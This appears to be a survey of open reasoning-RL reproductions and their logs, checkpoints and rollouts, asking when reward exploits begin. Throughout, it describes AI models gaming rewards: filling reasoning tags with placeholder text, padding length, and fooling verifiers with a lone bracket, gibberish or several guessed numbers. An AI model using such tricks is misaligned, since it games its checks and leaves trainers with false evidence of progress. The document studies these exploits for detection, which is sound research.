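# Open reasoning-RL reproductions: what their logs, checkpoints and rollouts show about when reward exploits begin

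## How a reasoning-RL run works and how it can be gamed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. One of the main ways to train such a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems, a verifier (a program or a second model) checks each attempt, and the result is the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, traces the name to the training recipe of Tülu 3. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a separate reward model that imitates human preferences. Raschka notes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that RLVR can use a calculator or a compiler instead of this reward model, which is usually a full language model.

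The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers applied RLVR directly to a base model, meaning a network trained only to continue text, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. This variant is now called zero RL. During training, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and its answers grew longer. DeepSeek published the weights and described a recipe simple enough for others to try. The base model had 671 billion parameters, however, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it was unclear whether smaller and weaker open models would respond the same way. Several groups set out to test this. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Logic-RL, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO among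 the early reproduction efforts.

### One training step

A step is one cycle of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the model. It goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question, Zeng and colleagues 8. One such answer, together with its prompt and its reward, is a rollout.
2. A program pulls the final answer out of the text, usually from an agreed place such as a box at the end.
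3. The verifier compares this final answer with a reference answer, or runs it against tests if it is code, and returns 1 or 0.
4. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse each answer did than the other answers to the same prompt.
5. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

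(DeepSeek counts differently. Its "step" is a single policy update on 512 answers, and it sampled 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 updates. The 10,400 steps of R1-Zero therefore come to 650 cycles of sampling, which matters to anyone who compares step numbers between projects.)

The algorithm in the fourth item is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

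A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Take 8 answers of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the standard deviation arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

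The update assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so it reinforces filler as much as the step that found the solution. The algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to limit how far a single update can move the model. DeepSeek also added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

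As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If only 1 answer in 8 earns the reward, its advantage rises to about +2.65. So if seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes because of a flaw in the verifier, that answer is reinforced more strongly than a correct answer in the worked example above. If all 8 answers earn the reward, or none does, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the policy loss (He and colleagues drop such groups from the batch).

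### Verifiers and their errors

A rule-based verifier applies hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset, because a rule may reject "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3 hours". The verifiers also rejected more correct answers as the model being tested got stronger.

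A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. Generative verifiers write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, while discriminative verifiers output the verdict directly. Model-based verifiers tolerate differences in notation, but they also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of 500 mathematics problems, a model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, whereas a rule-based one accepted none but rejected 10.4% of right ones. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) in large-scale training.

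Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Unit tests, which are also deterministic programs, tend to err by accepting code that fails on inputs they don't cover. For training, the rate of such errors matters less than their pattern. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit an error tied to some feature of the answer, such as an opening phrase or a stray symbol, once it produces that feature often enough for the updates to reinforce it.

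### Three kinds of exploit

Format gaming means earning reward for laying out an answer as required without doing the task itself. Suppose a run gives one point for placing reasoning between two tags and another for the right result. A model can earn the first point every time by writing "I will now consider this carefully" between the tags and then guessing. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model trained on logic puzzles filled the reasoning space with phrases like "thinking process here", which is close to the placeholder text in the prompt.

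Length exploitation means making answers longer or shorter because the loss or the reward favors it, with no gain in correctness. For example, the usual GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its length, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words. A model stuck on a geometry problem could then lower the penalty per word by restating the same paragraph forty times. Greater length alone doesn't prove exploitation, since a model that has learned to check its work also writes more.

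Verifier exploitation means producing answers that the verifier accepts but that do not solve the task as intended. For example, if the verifier searches the answer box for the reference number, 14, the model can write "12, 13, 14 or 15" and be marked correct.

The phrase "as intended" in that last definition makes it depend on what the designer wanted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model should infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the verifier only checks whether the output labels those examples correctly. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one. The labels were all correct, but the answer was wrong if the designer wanted a rule. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that if the reward in mathematics should track valid reasoning, a correct result from flawed working is already a false positive. Anyone dating an exploit must first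 decide what the reward was meant to track, because a looser standard gives a later date or none at all.

### Onset

Onset is the first training step at which an exploit appears more often than in the starting model, by more than sampling noise would explain. The starting model is the baseline because base models already write empty reasoning or stray symbols now and then.

The exploit rate measured at a single step is noisier than the number of rollouts suggests. Take a step with 64 prompts and 8 answers to each, 512 rollouts in all, and a starting model that shows the exploit in 1% of a sample of the same size. If rollouts were independent, a rise to 3% would be a little over two standard errors above the start. But answers to the same prompt tend to go wrong together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures within groups of eight, though the shared difficulty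 of the prompt may explain part of it. If exploits cluster to the same degree, 512 rollouts carry about as much information as 512 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 109, independent ones, and the rate has to reach roughly 6% to be two standard errors above the start. In a run of a thousand steps, about twenty will exceed that threshold by chance, so a rise has to persist before it counts as an onset.

Other papers define onset differently. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) puts it at the first step where at least half of the rollouts hack, which is easier to spot and comes later. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires two measures to pass their thresholds together. The first is the gap between the training reward and a cleaner score, and the second is the share of high-scoring answers that use the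 shortcut. Wang and colleagues try twelve pairs of thresholds and report the most frequent result with its range. That range was steps 68 to 79 in one run and 301 to 443 in another, so an onset step given without its definition can be off by well over a hundred steps. Deng and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different steps, so an onset step applies only to the run it was measured in.

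Knowing when an exploit begins may help distinguish a habit learned on one loophole from a general drive for high scores. Suppose a model starts to fool its answer checker at step 300. Researchers can test checkpoints from before and after that step on tasks unrelated to the checker. A narrow habit should not affect behavior on those tasks, but a broader tendency should. If the broader tendency appears before step 300, the exploit was more likely a symptom of it than its source. Deng and colleagues mention the worry that hacking in training may carry over into harmful actions once a model is in use. Some evidence suggests that models don't have this tendency by default. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment with a known loophole, only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning alone. This result doesn't show whether those two learned a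 narrow habit or a broader tendency.

### Why one curve is not enough

Finding when a reward exploit begins requires measuring both the reward used in training and, independently, what that reward was meant to track. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain why in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The reward curve shows p. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward curve rises 20 points, but the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 30%.

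Moya and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If two cases have the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in only one of them, no detector can tell them apart from the training record alone, even if the record includes every answer, verdict and gradient. Correctness affects the updates only through the verifier, so training proceeds in the same way in both cases and the two records have the same distribution. The proof assumes that nobody adds knowledge of what a correct answer is. A person who opens a saved rollout and finds a single bracket where the answer should be does add such knowledge, so reading rollouts can still reveal an exploit that the reward curve alone can't. In a small language-model test with a verifier that checked only the last two digits of the output, their model ended with 99.4% of its answers accepted and 2.2% correct. They had primed it with examples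 of the shortcut, so the size of that gap doesn't indicate how large it would be in ordinary runs.

Huang and colleagues saw a reward exploit emerge in a run where nobody had planted one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on mathematics problems, using a rule-based verifier backed up by a small model they had fine-tuned to check answers. At each checkpoint they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, grade them too. The two scores stayed close until about iteration 450, when the training reward surged and GPT-4o's grades did not. The model had learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. Without GPT-4o's grades, the surge might have been mistaken for a real improvement. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original on a fixed test set, but the scores did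 not diverge in runs that used the original or the rules alone.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that high reward usually goes with real quality early in training but stops doing so later, once optimization pushes the model toward kinds of answers that the evaluator handles badly. Reward can also rise because the model has merely learned the notation the verifier prefers, for example when the verifier rejects one correct answer in seven for its notation. That is neither better mathematics nor an exploit, but the reward curve looks the same in all three cases.

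The second measure has errors of its own. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers for flaws before training starts, explicitly treats its strict verifier as a proxy for the truth, and a false-positive rate of zero means only that no false positives were found in the cases tried. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two human annotators on 1,000 answers and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). The second measure does need to be independent, meaning that it does not share the first one's blind spots and that the model never trained against it.

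### What a run can leave behind

An outsider who wants to make both measurements depends on what the run's owners saved and released. There are six things to look for:

- Code fixes how the run sampled, scored and updated, including the exact rules of the verifier.
- Data means the prompts and reference answers, ideally in the order in which the run used them.
- Training curves plot averages over a batch or test set, such as reward or answer length, against the step.
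- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights from before the end of the run, and anyone can sample new answers from them.
- Rollouts are the very answers that the updates acted on, with their prompts and rewards.
- Optimizer state holds the running averages of past gradients that the optimizer keeps beside the weights, and without it a run resumed from a checkpoint will not continue as the original did.

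## What each project published

Teams that publish reasoning runs use "checkpoint", "data" and "open" loosely. In February 2025, Zeng and colleagues announced the release of two "checkpoints", meaning two finished models. Other teams call their data open when they have released the training problems but not the model's answers. An account of what a project released therefore has to list each item with a date, because teams add files later and sometimes announce files before uploading them.

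Four of the releases below are among the first reproductions. SimpleRL-Zoo applied zero RL to ten base models, and Open-Reasoner-Zero applied it at four model sizes. ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR's *DAPO* (2025) presents a training algorithm with supporting software, tested on a 32-billion-parameter model. Skywork, a Chinese developer, published Skywork-OR1 (2025), a set of models for mathematics and code.

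The later releases are more varied. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on computers that outsiders contributed. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) claims to have opened every stage of its models' development. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess and on mathematics for *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Two model collections hold checkpoints from that work, Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* and pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models*.

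In the table, "not listed" means the project's own page or paper did not mention the item as of the date shown. "Promised" means the team said it would release the item later.

| Release | State as of | Code | Data | Public training log | Final weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Training rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | after 24 March 2025 | yes | prompts | not listed | ten models | promised ("some") | not listed |
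| Open-Reasoner-Zero | undated model page | link to GitHub | not listed | not listed | four policies, four critics, one further 14B model | not listed | not listed |
| DAPO | 8 April 2025 | yes | prompts | linked, early version only | one 32B model | not listed | not listed |
| Skywork-OR1 | 13 April 2025 | yes | prompts | not listed | three models | not listed | not listed |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025, collection seen in 2026 | yes | 285,000 tasks | not listed | one 32B model | not listed | not listed |
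| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (7B) | December 2025 | yes | prompts | linked in the paper, promised on the model cards | seven models | claimed in general terms, no steps named | not listed |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct (7B) | undated model cards | yes | prompts | linked in the paper | yes | announced as released, spacing not given | not listed |
| Chess-RL-Models | 2026 | yes | linked in the paper | not listed | most of 28 runs | every 100 steps, with gaps | not listed |
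| Math-Models | 2026 | not listed | names of public datasets | none | 15 runs | every 100 steps to step 3,000 | not listed |

The last column is the same all the way down. None of the nine releases lists the answers its model trained on.

### Releases that stop at the final weights

SimpleRL-Zoo could have become a good archive. Zeng and colleagues released their code and all ten models on 24 March 2025, and wrote that they would "also release some of the intermediate checkpoints to support future research". They did not specify which models or steps. The checkpoints probably existed, since the published command for Qwen2.5-7B saves the model every 5 steps. A run at that size took about 100 steps, which makes 20 checkpoints. At 2 bytes per parameter, each is about 14 GB, or 280 GB for the run.

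They also published tools that could help find when a reward exploit begins. One script evaluates every saved checkpoint, can include step 0 (the base model), and writes the average answer length and truncation rate to a file. Another tool displays answers from different steps side by side. An outsider who has only the final weights can use these tools to compare only the base model and the final model.

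Unlike the other projects' model pages, Open-Reasoner-Zero's includes four critics alongside its four final policies, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A critic is a second network that estimates, partway through an answer, how much reward the finished answer will earn. GRPO doesn't use one. A critic might show which phrases became associated with reward during training, even if they have nothing to do with solving the problem. But these critics also come from the end of training, so they can't show when the association formed.

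DAPO's developers did publish a training log, though for a different run from the one that made the project known. As of 8 April 2025, ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR linked to a public record of an early version that reached 44% on AIME 2024, whereas the full method reached 50%. The early version lacked two components:

- The token-level loss gives every token in the batch equal weight, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a lighter penalty per word.
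- Dynamic sampling throws out prompts whose answers all earned the same reward and draws new ones until the batch is full.

Both omissions matter for dating an exploit. The first changes the incentive to write long answers, and the second changes which answers enter the averages. The developers obtained the 50% result on an internal codebase, and in April they had not yet verified the public script for the full method. The log, the 50% result and the public script for reproducing it therefore came from three different setups. If the log shows answers suddenly getting longer at some step, that happened in the early version, and nothing links that step to the run behind the 50% result.

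The project's home page, *DAPO*, lists the verifiers among the open parts, which helps anyone searching the scoring rules for flaws. verl, the training library that DAPO builds on, has its own page for the method, *Recipe* (2025). That page was updated on 19 June 2025, so the logs may have changed since April.

On 13 April 2025, Skywork released two 7B models, a 32B model, the code, and a dataset of about 110,000 mathematics problems and 14,000 coding questions. Skywork described the two general-purpose models as previews and announced final versions within two weeks. The model card includes an image plotting one 7B model's test score on AIME against the training step, but not the underlying data.

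For the later 32B model, He and colleagues marked on a similar plot the points they had selected as final checkpoints. Selecting checkpoints this way is sensible for producing a good model, but it means "final weights" may come from the best step instead of the last one. A team that picks its best step is likely to leave out any later stretch in which the model learned to fool the verifier, so a final model without exploits is weak evidence that none appeared during the run.

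### INTELLECT-2's rollouts and weights

In most runs the same cluster writes the answers and updates the model, and the answers need never leave its memory. INTELLECT-2 was different because computers outside Prime Intellect's control wrote the answers. Every rollout had to go into a file, and every new version of the model had to travel to the contributors. One cycle worked as follows:

1. The training cluster updates the weights. SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's distribution software, splits the 62 GB file into pieces and sends them out through relay servers. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average.
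2. Each contributing computer puts the pieces together and compares a checksum with the one from the training cluster. It then asks a central server for the earliest step that still lacks rollouts.
3. The computer writes answers to a set of problems. A seed built from its address, the step number and its count of earlier submissions determines the problems, so a contributor can't pick easy ones.
4. It stores the answers and their scores in a Parquet file (a common format for large tables) and uploads the file to a remote folder. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), a notice on a shared ledger then alerts the validators.
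5. The validators inspect the file. If it passes, the training cluster reads it. If it fails, the contributor receives a penalty and loses its place in the pool.

The main inspection tool is TOPLOC. While the model generates text, the contributor's computer records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model in a single pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints. They would not match if the contributor had used a smaller or compressed model. Because a contributor could save money by cutting answers short, validators also check that each answer either reached the length limit or ended with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

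These checks catch cheating by contributors. They do nothing about cheating by the model. An answer that fools the mathematics checker passes every one of them, provided that the right model wrote it. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a test that rewards lie within an allowed range, but none that recomputes them. If the files became public, anyone using them would have to grade the answers again, both because the verifier might be wrong and because a stranger's computer reported the score. (The team did take one precaution against reward hacking. Code earned nothing for passing only some of its tests, so that memorizing the public test cases would not pay.)

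Even with the files, two features of the run would make it hard to date the start of an exploit. First, broadcasting the weights was slow, so contributors generated each batch with weights that were at least two steps old. A change visible in the rollouts for step 200 would therefore come from the model at step 198 or earlier. Second, the training cluster collected answers until it had a full batch from prompts with mixed results, so a prompt would drop out once all 16 of its answers exploited the same flaw and earned the reward. The share of exploits among the answers used for training could then level off, or even fall, while the model exploited the flaw more often. DAPO's dynamic sampling would have the same effect.

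INTELLECT-2 also began from QwQ-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If QwQ-32B had learned an exploit by then, that exploit would have no onset in the INTELLECT-2 run unless it became more frequent.

The pipeline left no public archive. The relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, to save disk space and because the system usually discarded rollouts from older versions. Each training step took about 22 minutes, so five versions cover a little under two hours of the two weeks of experiments. The public couldn't have downloaded the weights while they were on the relays, because the relays accepted connections only from computers known to be active in the pool. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report what happened to the uploaded rollout files. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* collection on Hugging Face, the site where most of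 these teams host their models, contains two items, the final model and the set of 285,000 tasks, both dated 13 May 2025.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (10 July 2025) later announced four million reasoning traces with rewards, produced on 1,253 contributed GPUs. The traces came from other models, not INTELLECT-2, so they do not supply its missing rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote the answers in the part meant for supervised fine-tuning. Two smaller Qwen3 models and a Qwen3 model distilled by DeepSeek attempted the tasks in the other part, so that their pass rates could be used to measure difficulty.

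The models were not being trained when they generated these traces. Like training rollouts, the traces include prompts, answers and rewards, but they aren't tied to training steps. Researchers could use them to look for weaknesses in the verifiers, but not to determine when a model found one. Prime Intellect planned to base its next distributed run on this dataset and named INTELLECT-3 as the model it was working toward.

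### What it costs to keep a run

Storage does not explain the empty last column of the table. Each step of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 prompts. The main run asked for answers of between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, with an average target of 6,000. Software can store a token as a number of 4 bytes, which gives

4,096 answers × 6,000 tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 98 MB

for one step. A single 62 GB checkpoint takes up as much space as the rollouts of about 630 steps. The estimate depends on the average length, and the model did not learn to keep to its targets precisely. But suppose that every answer had run to the limit of 32,768 tokens. One step would then need 537 MB, and a checkpoint would still equal 115 steps of rollouts.

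For an imaginary run of 1,000 steps at this scale, the choices look like this:

| What the team keeps | Space |
|---|---|
| All rollouts used for training | 98 GB |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps | 620 GB |
| A checkpoint every 10 steps | 6.2 TB |
| A checkpoint every step | 62 TB |

Prompts and rewards add little to the first row. The answers the filter rejected could add more, depending on how many there are. Optimizer state would greatly enlarge the other three rows. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. At 4 bytes each, these take up about 256 GB for 32 billion parameters, four times the size of the weights.

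A complete set of rollouts would also track the run more closely than any practical set of checkpoints, since it includes every step. But only a checkpoint lets a researcher test the model on problems that weren't in the run. Storing all the rollouts and ten checkpoints would take 718 GB in the example, about 16% more than the checkpoints alone.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 makes the broadest claim of any team in the table. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the Olmo 3 release includes "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency" needed to create the models. The part relevant to reasoning research is RL-Zero, a group of 7B models that Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning directly from its own base model. The first version has five models (mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mix), and version 3.1 adds two more. In *Olmo 3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects,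 Nathan Lambert describes the RL-Zero models as controlled experiments for researchers.

Unlike any of the early reproductions, RL-Zero starts from a base model whose pretraining text is public. Ettinger and colleagues point out that hidden pretraining data can confuse RLVR experiments. For instance, a meaningless reward may appear to work as well as a true one if the model has already seen the test problems. They therefore removed overlaps between the RL-Zero problems and the earlier training data. Open pretraining data would also help researchers study exploits. If a model starts to open its answers with an empty phrase that the verifier rewards, a researcher can search the pretraining text to see whether the phrase was common there.

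The evidence that Ai2 released intermediate checkpoints from reinforcement learning is less clear than the general claim. The paper's explicit statement that Ai2 released all its intermediate checkpoints is in the section on training the base model, before any reinforcement learning. The paper's opening list includes links to training logs for RL-Zero, but the logs are listed as "coming soon" on two of Ai2's model cards, *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Code* and the later *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*. The paper's links are the better place to look for the logs. The cards are also not reliable in every detail, since the 3.1 mathematics card lists the coding dataset as the training data in one place and the mathematics dataset in another.

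The model cards for Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* and *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math* name no saved step apart from the final checkpoint. The code model's file list shows that its default download (14.6 GB) comes from step 3,000. The math model's default download comes from step 2,000. Hugging Face repositories can hold other versions on separate branches that visitors don't see at first. One of the code model's file notes mentions a change "on branch main", which may hint at other branches but doesn't confirm that they exist.

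In the model card for Olmo-3-7B-Think, a related model that writes out its reasoning, Ai2 states that it has released checkpoints named "step_XXXX", with step 1,375 as the example, and gives a short command to list them. The card for *Olmo 3 7B Instruct OPSA*, which the user Tuwhy built on the Instruct version, has the same text with step 300 as the example. The command works on any Hugging Face repository, so an outsider can use it to check the RL-Zero models for checkpoints before planning a study.

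The Think and Instruct checkpoints can only partly replace saved RL-Zero steps. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning, so they had already seen many examples of the expected layout. Format gaming that would emerge in the first RL steps from a base model might never appear in them, or might be there from the start. This difference should matter less for exploits that develop late and depend on the verifier.

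### One checkpoint every 100 steps

Pre2Post-Chess-RL lists 28 runs and 680 checkpoints, one every 100 steps plus the last step of each run. The longest runs lasted 5,000 steps, and seven of the runs that started from a 20-million-parameter model have 49 or 50 checkpoints each. A separate collection, *Chess SFT Models*, contains the starting models for reinforcement learning, which provide the baseline that the definition of onset requires.

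Even this release is incomplete. Twelve other models from the study are missing because they had no usable weights when the team uploaded the rest. Ten of the twelve are in the two largest sizes on the list, 200 and 680 million parameters. One 680-million-parameter run has a single checkpoint, at step 2,000, and another has four, all between steps 1,200 and 1,900. A 20-million-parameter run has 32 checkpoints over 5,000 steps instead of the full 50. The general description of one checkpoint per 100 steps doesn't hold for every run, so anyone trying to date a change has to check the list of steps for that run.

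The checkpoints can be this dense because the models are tiny. At 2 bytes per parameter, all 680 take up about 91 GB, or one and a half times as much as a single INTELLECT-2 checkpoint.

The models also reason in chess moves and use no natural language. Shen and colleagues gave them a vocabulary of 81 tokens and encoded each move as four of these: the piece, where it starts, where it lands, and a flag for special cases such as castling. The models first learned to continue games that people had played online. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to reason by writing out several possible continuations between two markers before choosing a move. During reinforcement learning, the model plays a puzzle one move at a time and earns a reward of 1 only if every move matches the known solution. The first wrong move ends the attempt.

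That setup leaves little for a model to exploit, because the verifier requires an exact match. There is no answer box to fill with several guesses and no notation for a checker to misread. The verifier could still reject a good move if a puzzle had a second one as good as the listed one. Since the reward depends only on the moves played, a model could in principle fill the space between the markers with continuations that have no bearing on its choice, which would resemble the empty reasoning in language models. Searching for stock phrases would not reveal this, so a researcher would have to test whether changing the continuations changes the move. For studying verifier exploitation, the chess checkpoints are most useful as a control, since they come from a long run in which one would expect to find none.

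Math-Models is closer to an ordinary reasoning run. It contains a language model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at 15 points in pretraining, from 10.5 to 200 billion tokens. The team put each of these 15 versions through supervised fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions, then GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public problem set. pre-to-post-olmo describes checkpoints saved every 100 steps up to step 3,000, so each run should have 30, for a total of 450. The fine-tuned models are also included. Researchers can therefore measure how often an exploit appears at the start and at each saved step, and check whether it begins earlier or later in models with more pretraining.

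The saved steps are 100 apart, so an onset between two of them could be dated only to within a 100-step window. The earlier of the two onsets that Wang and colleagues dated, at steps 68 to 79, would fall before the first saved step here.

The collection also lacks training logs and optimizer state. The model card gives the algorithm and the problem set but not the rule used to judge whether answers were correct. Searching for verifier exploitation requires that rule, so anyone who samples new answers from these checkpoints must first get it from the study's code or paper.

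## Format compliance in the training curves

None of the nine releases lists its training rollouts, so an outsider who wants to know when a model learned the required answer layout has to start from the published plots. Format is easy to measure because a regular expression can check whether an answer's tags are in the right places, and a team can log the result at every step without running a second grader. However, the share of well-formatted answers rises in a healthy run and would rise in the same way when format gaming begins.

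### A format curve without a format reward

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest curve of this kind. The training gave no reward for format. A program compared the text between the answer tags with the reference and returned 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The share of answers in the requested layout still rose quickly early in training, and the base model already produced that layout with high probability before RL.

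The prompt probably accounts for much of the format compliance. It describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, and it names a pair of tags for each part. It repeats that the answer must go inside the answer tags and adds that a program will extract the final result from a LaTeX box. The template ends with the opening thinking tag, so a model that just continues the text is partway to compliance.

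Even with "no format reward", format affects the score, because the program reads only what is inside the answer tags and gives 0 to a correct result anywhere else. Let f be the share of answers in a format the program can read, and c the share of those that are correct. The reward curve then shows f × c. If f rises from 60% to 95% while c stays at 30%, the reward rises from 18% to 28.5%, although the model has learned no mathematics. This rise comes from learning the format, and there is no reason to call it gaming, since the right format gets no reward without a correct answer.

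Hu and colleagues also plotted the training reward, so a reader can estimate c at each step by dividing the reward by the format share, provided that the plotted layout is the one the reward program needs. They sampled 64 answers to each of 128 prompts per step, or 8,192 rollouts. If the format curve covers all of them and the rollouts are independent, its standard error at a share of 50% is about 0.6 percentage points. If all 64 answers to a prompt shared the same layout, the error would rise to only 4.4 points. Such a curve could date a large change in format to within a few steps.

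Hu and colleagues also claim that complicated reward functions "could leave potential room for reward hacking", and they cite preliminary experiments that they do not describe. Elsewhere in the paper the claim gets stronger, and a minimal reward leaves no room for hacking at all. The weaker version is plausible, because dropping the format reward removes one way to earn points without a correct answer. The stronger one doesn't follow. The answer checker is still there, and the lone bracket in the run by Huang and colleagues earned its reward for correctness, not for layout. (Their verifier was partly a language model, so the same trick might fail against a rule-based checker, but rules have flaws of their own.)

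### A format penalty that did harm

Zeng and colleagues compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also gave −1 to any answer that broke the required format, for example by leaving the final result outside a box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly grew longer early in training, but the model did not become more accurate and eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well for a while, but later it lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter.

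Their explanation is that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty falls on correct attempts. Suppose two of eight answers are correct but unboxed and score −1, while the other six are wrong but boxed and score 0. The advantage formula then gives the correct answers −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58, so the update makes the correct answers less likely and the wrong ones more likely.

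This experiment shows that a format reward can do harm, but not that a model gamed it. Llama would have gamed the reward if it avoided the penalty by boxing guesses without working out the answers. Zeng and colleagues plot accuracy and response length but not the share of boxed answers, so their plots fit equally well with a model that learned to box guesses and one that never learned to box anything. They think Llama optimized for the format and failed to learn how to answer. Gaming is a less plausible explanation for Qwen, which already complied with the format and so had little format reward left to gain.

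Llama-3.1-8B and three other weak models received simpler prompts, because complex prompts often made training unstable. The starting compliance rate depends on what the prompt asks for, so a format curve from one of these models would not be directly comparable with one from the stronger models.

### Evasions found by reading the outputs

*Logic-RL* lists behaviors found while monitoring a 7B Qwen model's outputs for hacking. The model was being trained on puzzles in which each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Under an early version of the format rule, some of the behavior was plainly gaming. The model skipped the reasoning and answered directly, guessed repeatedly, or copied the question into the space meant for reasoning.

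Other items on the list are closer to untidy output. The model reasoned inside the answer tags, added irrelevant text next to the answer, or went back to thinking after it had already answered. In another item, the model arranged a correct answer so that the program could not extract it. This would have reduced the model's reward, so it is hard to see it as an exploit.

The developers then tightened the rule so that each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order. A correct format earned +1 and an incorrect one −1. They also added a score for the answer, which was +2 if right, −1.5 if wrong, and −2 if missing or unreadable. The thinking section had to contain genuine reasoning, but a regular expression can't check this, and the paper doesn't explain how they enforced it.

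Logic-RL describes its reward as nearly unhackable, and it helps that each puzzle has exactly one solution. But the reward still favors a correctly formatted guess over an unreadable answer. A puzzle with three characters has eight possible answers, so a random guess in the correct format earns 3 points one time in eight and −0.5 otherwise, or about −0.06 on average. An unreadable answer in the wrong format earns −3, so a model that can't yet solve the puzzle can gain almost three points on average by learning to guess in the correct format.

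*Logic-RL* does not report the step at which any of these evasions began. Revisions to the format rule make these steps harder to recover, because format scores from before and after a revision measure different things. The developers counted words such as "verify" over the first 1,800 steps to look for a sudden change in reasoning. Counting the stock phrase "thinking process here" in the same way would have shown when at least that evasion began.

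A more useful record for dating is the logbook of Open R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of DeepSeek's work, which lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, kept in public during April 2025. The runs tracked the format reward as a separate term, and the logbook links to their training logs. The entries tell a fairly untidy story:

- On 1 April the format reward had a weight of 0.2, and lewtun wondered whether that was enough for the model to learn it.
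- By 4 April the models had not learned it, possibly because the rule demanded exact line breaks around the tags.
- By 8 April the team had added a softer reward that tolerated a missing opening tag and different line breaks. The models then learned the strict format quickly, but training became unstable when format counted as much as accuracy.
- On 11 April lewtun recommended a weight of about 0.25 to 0.5. One run had still failed to learn the format and had begun to write very long answers.

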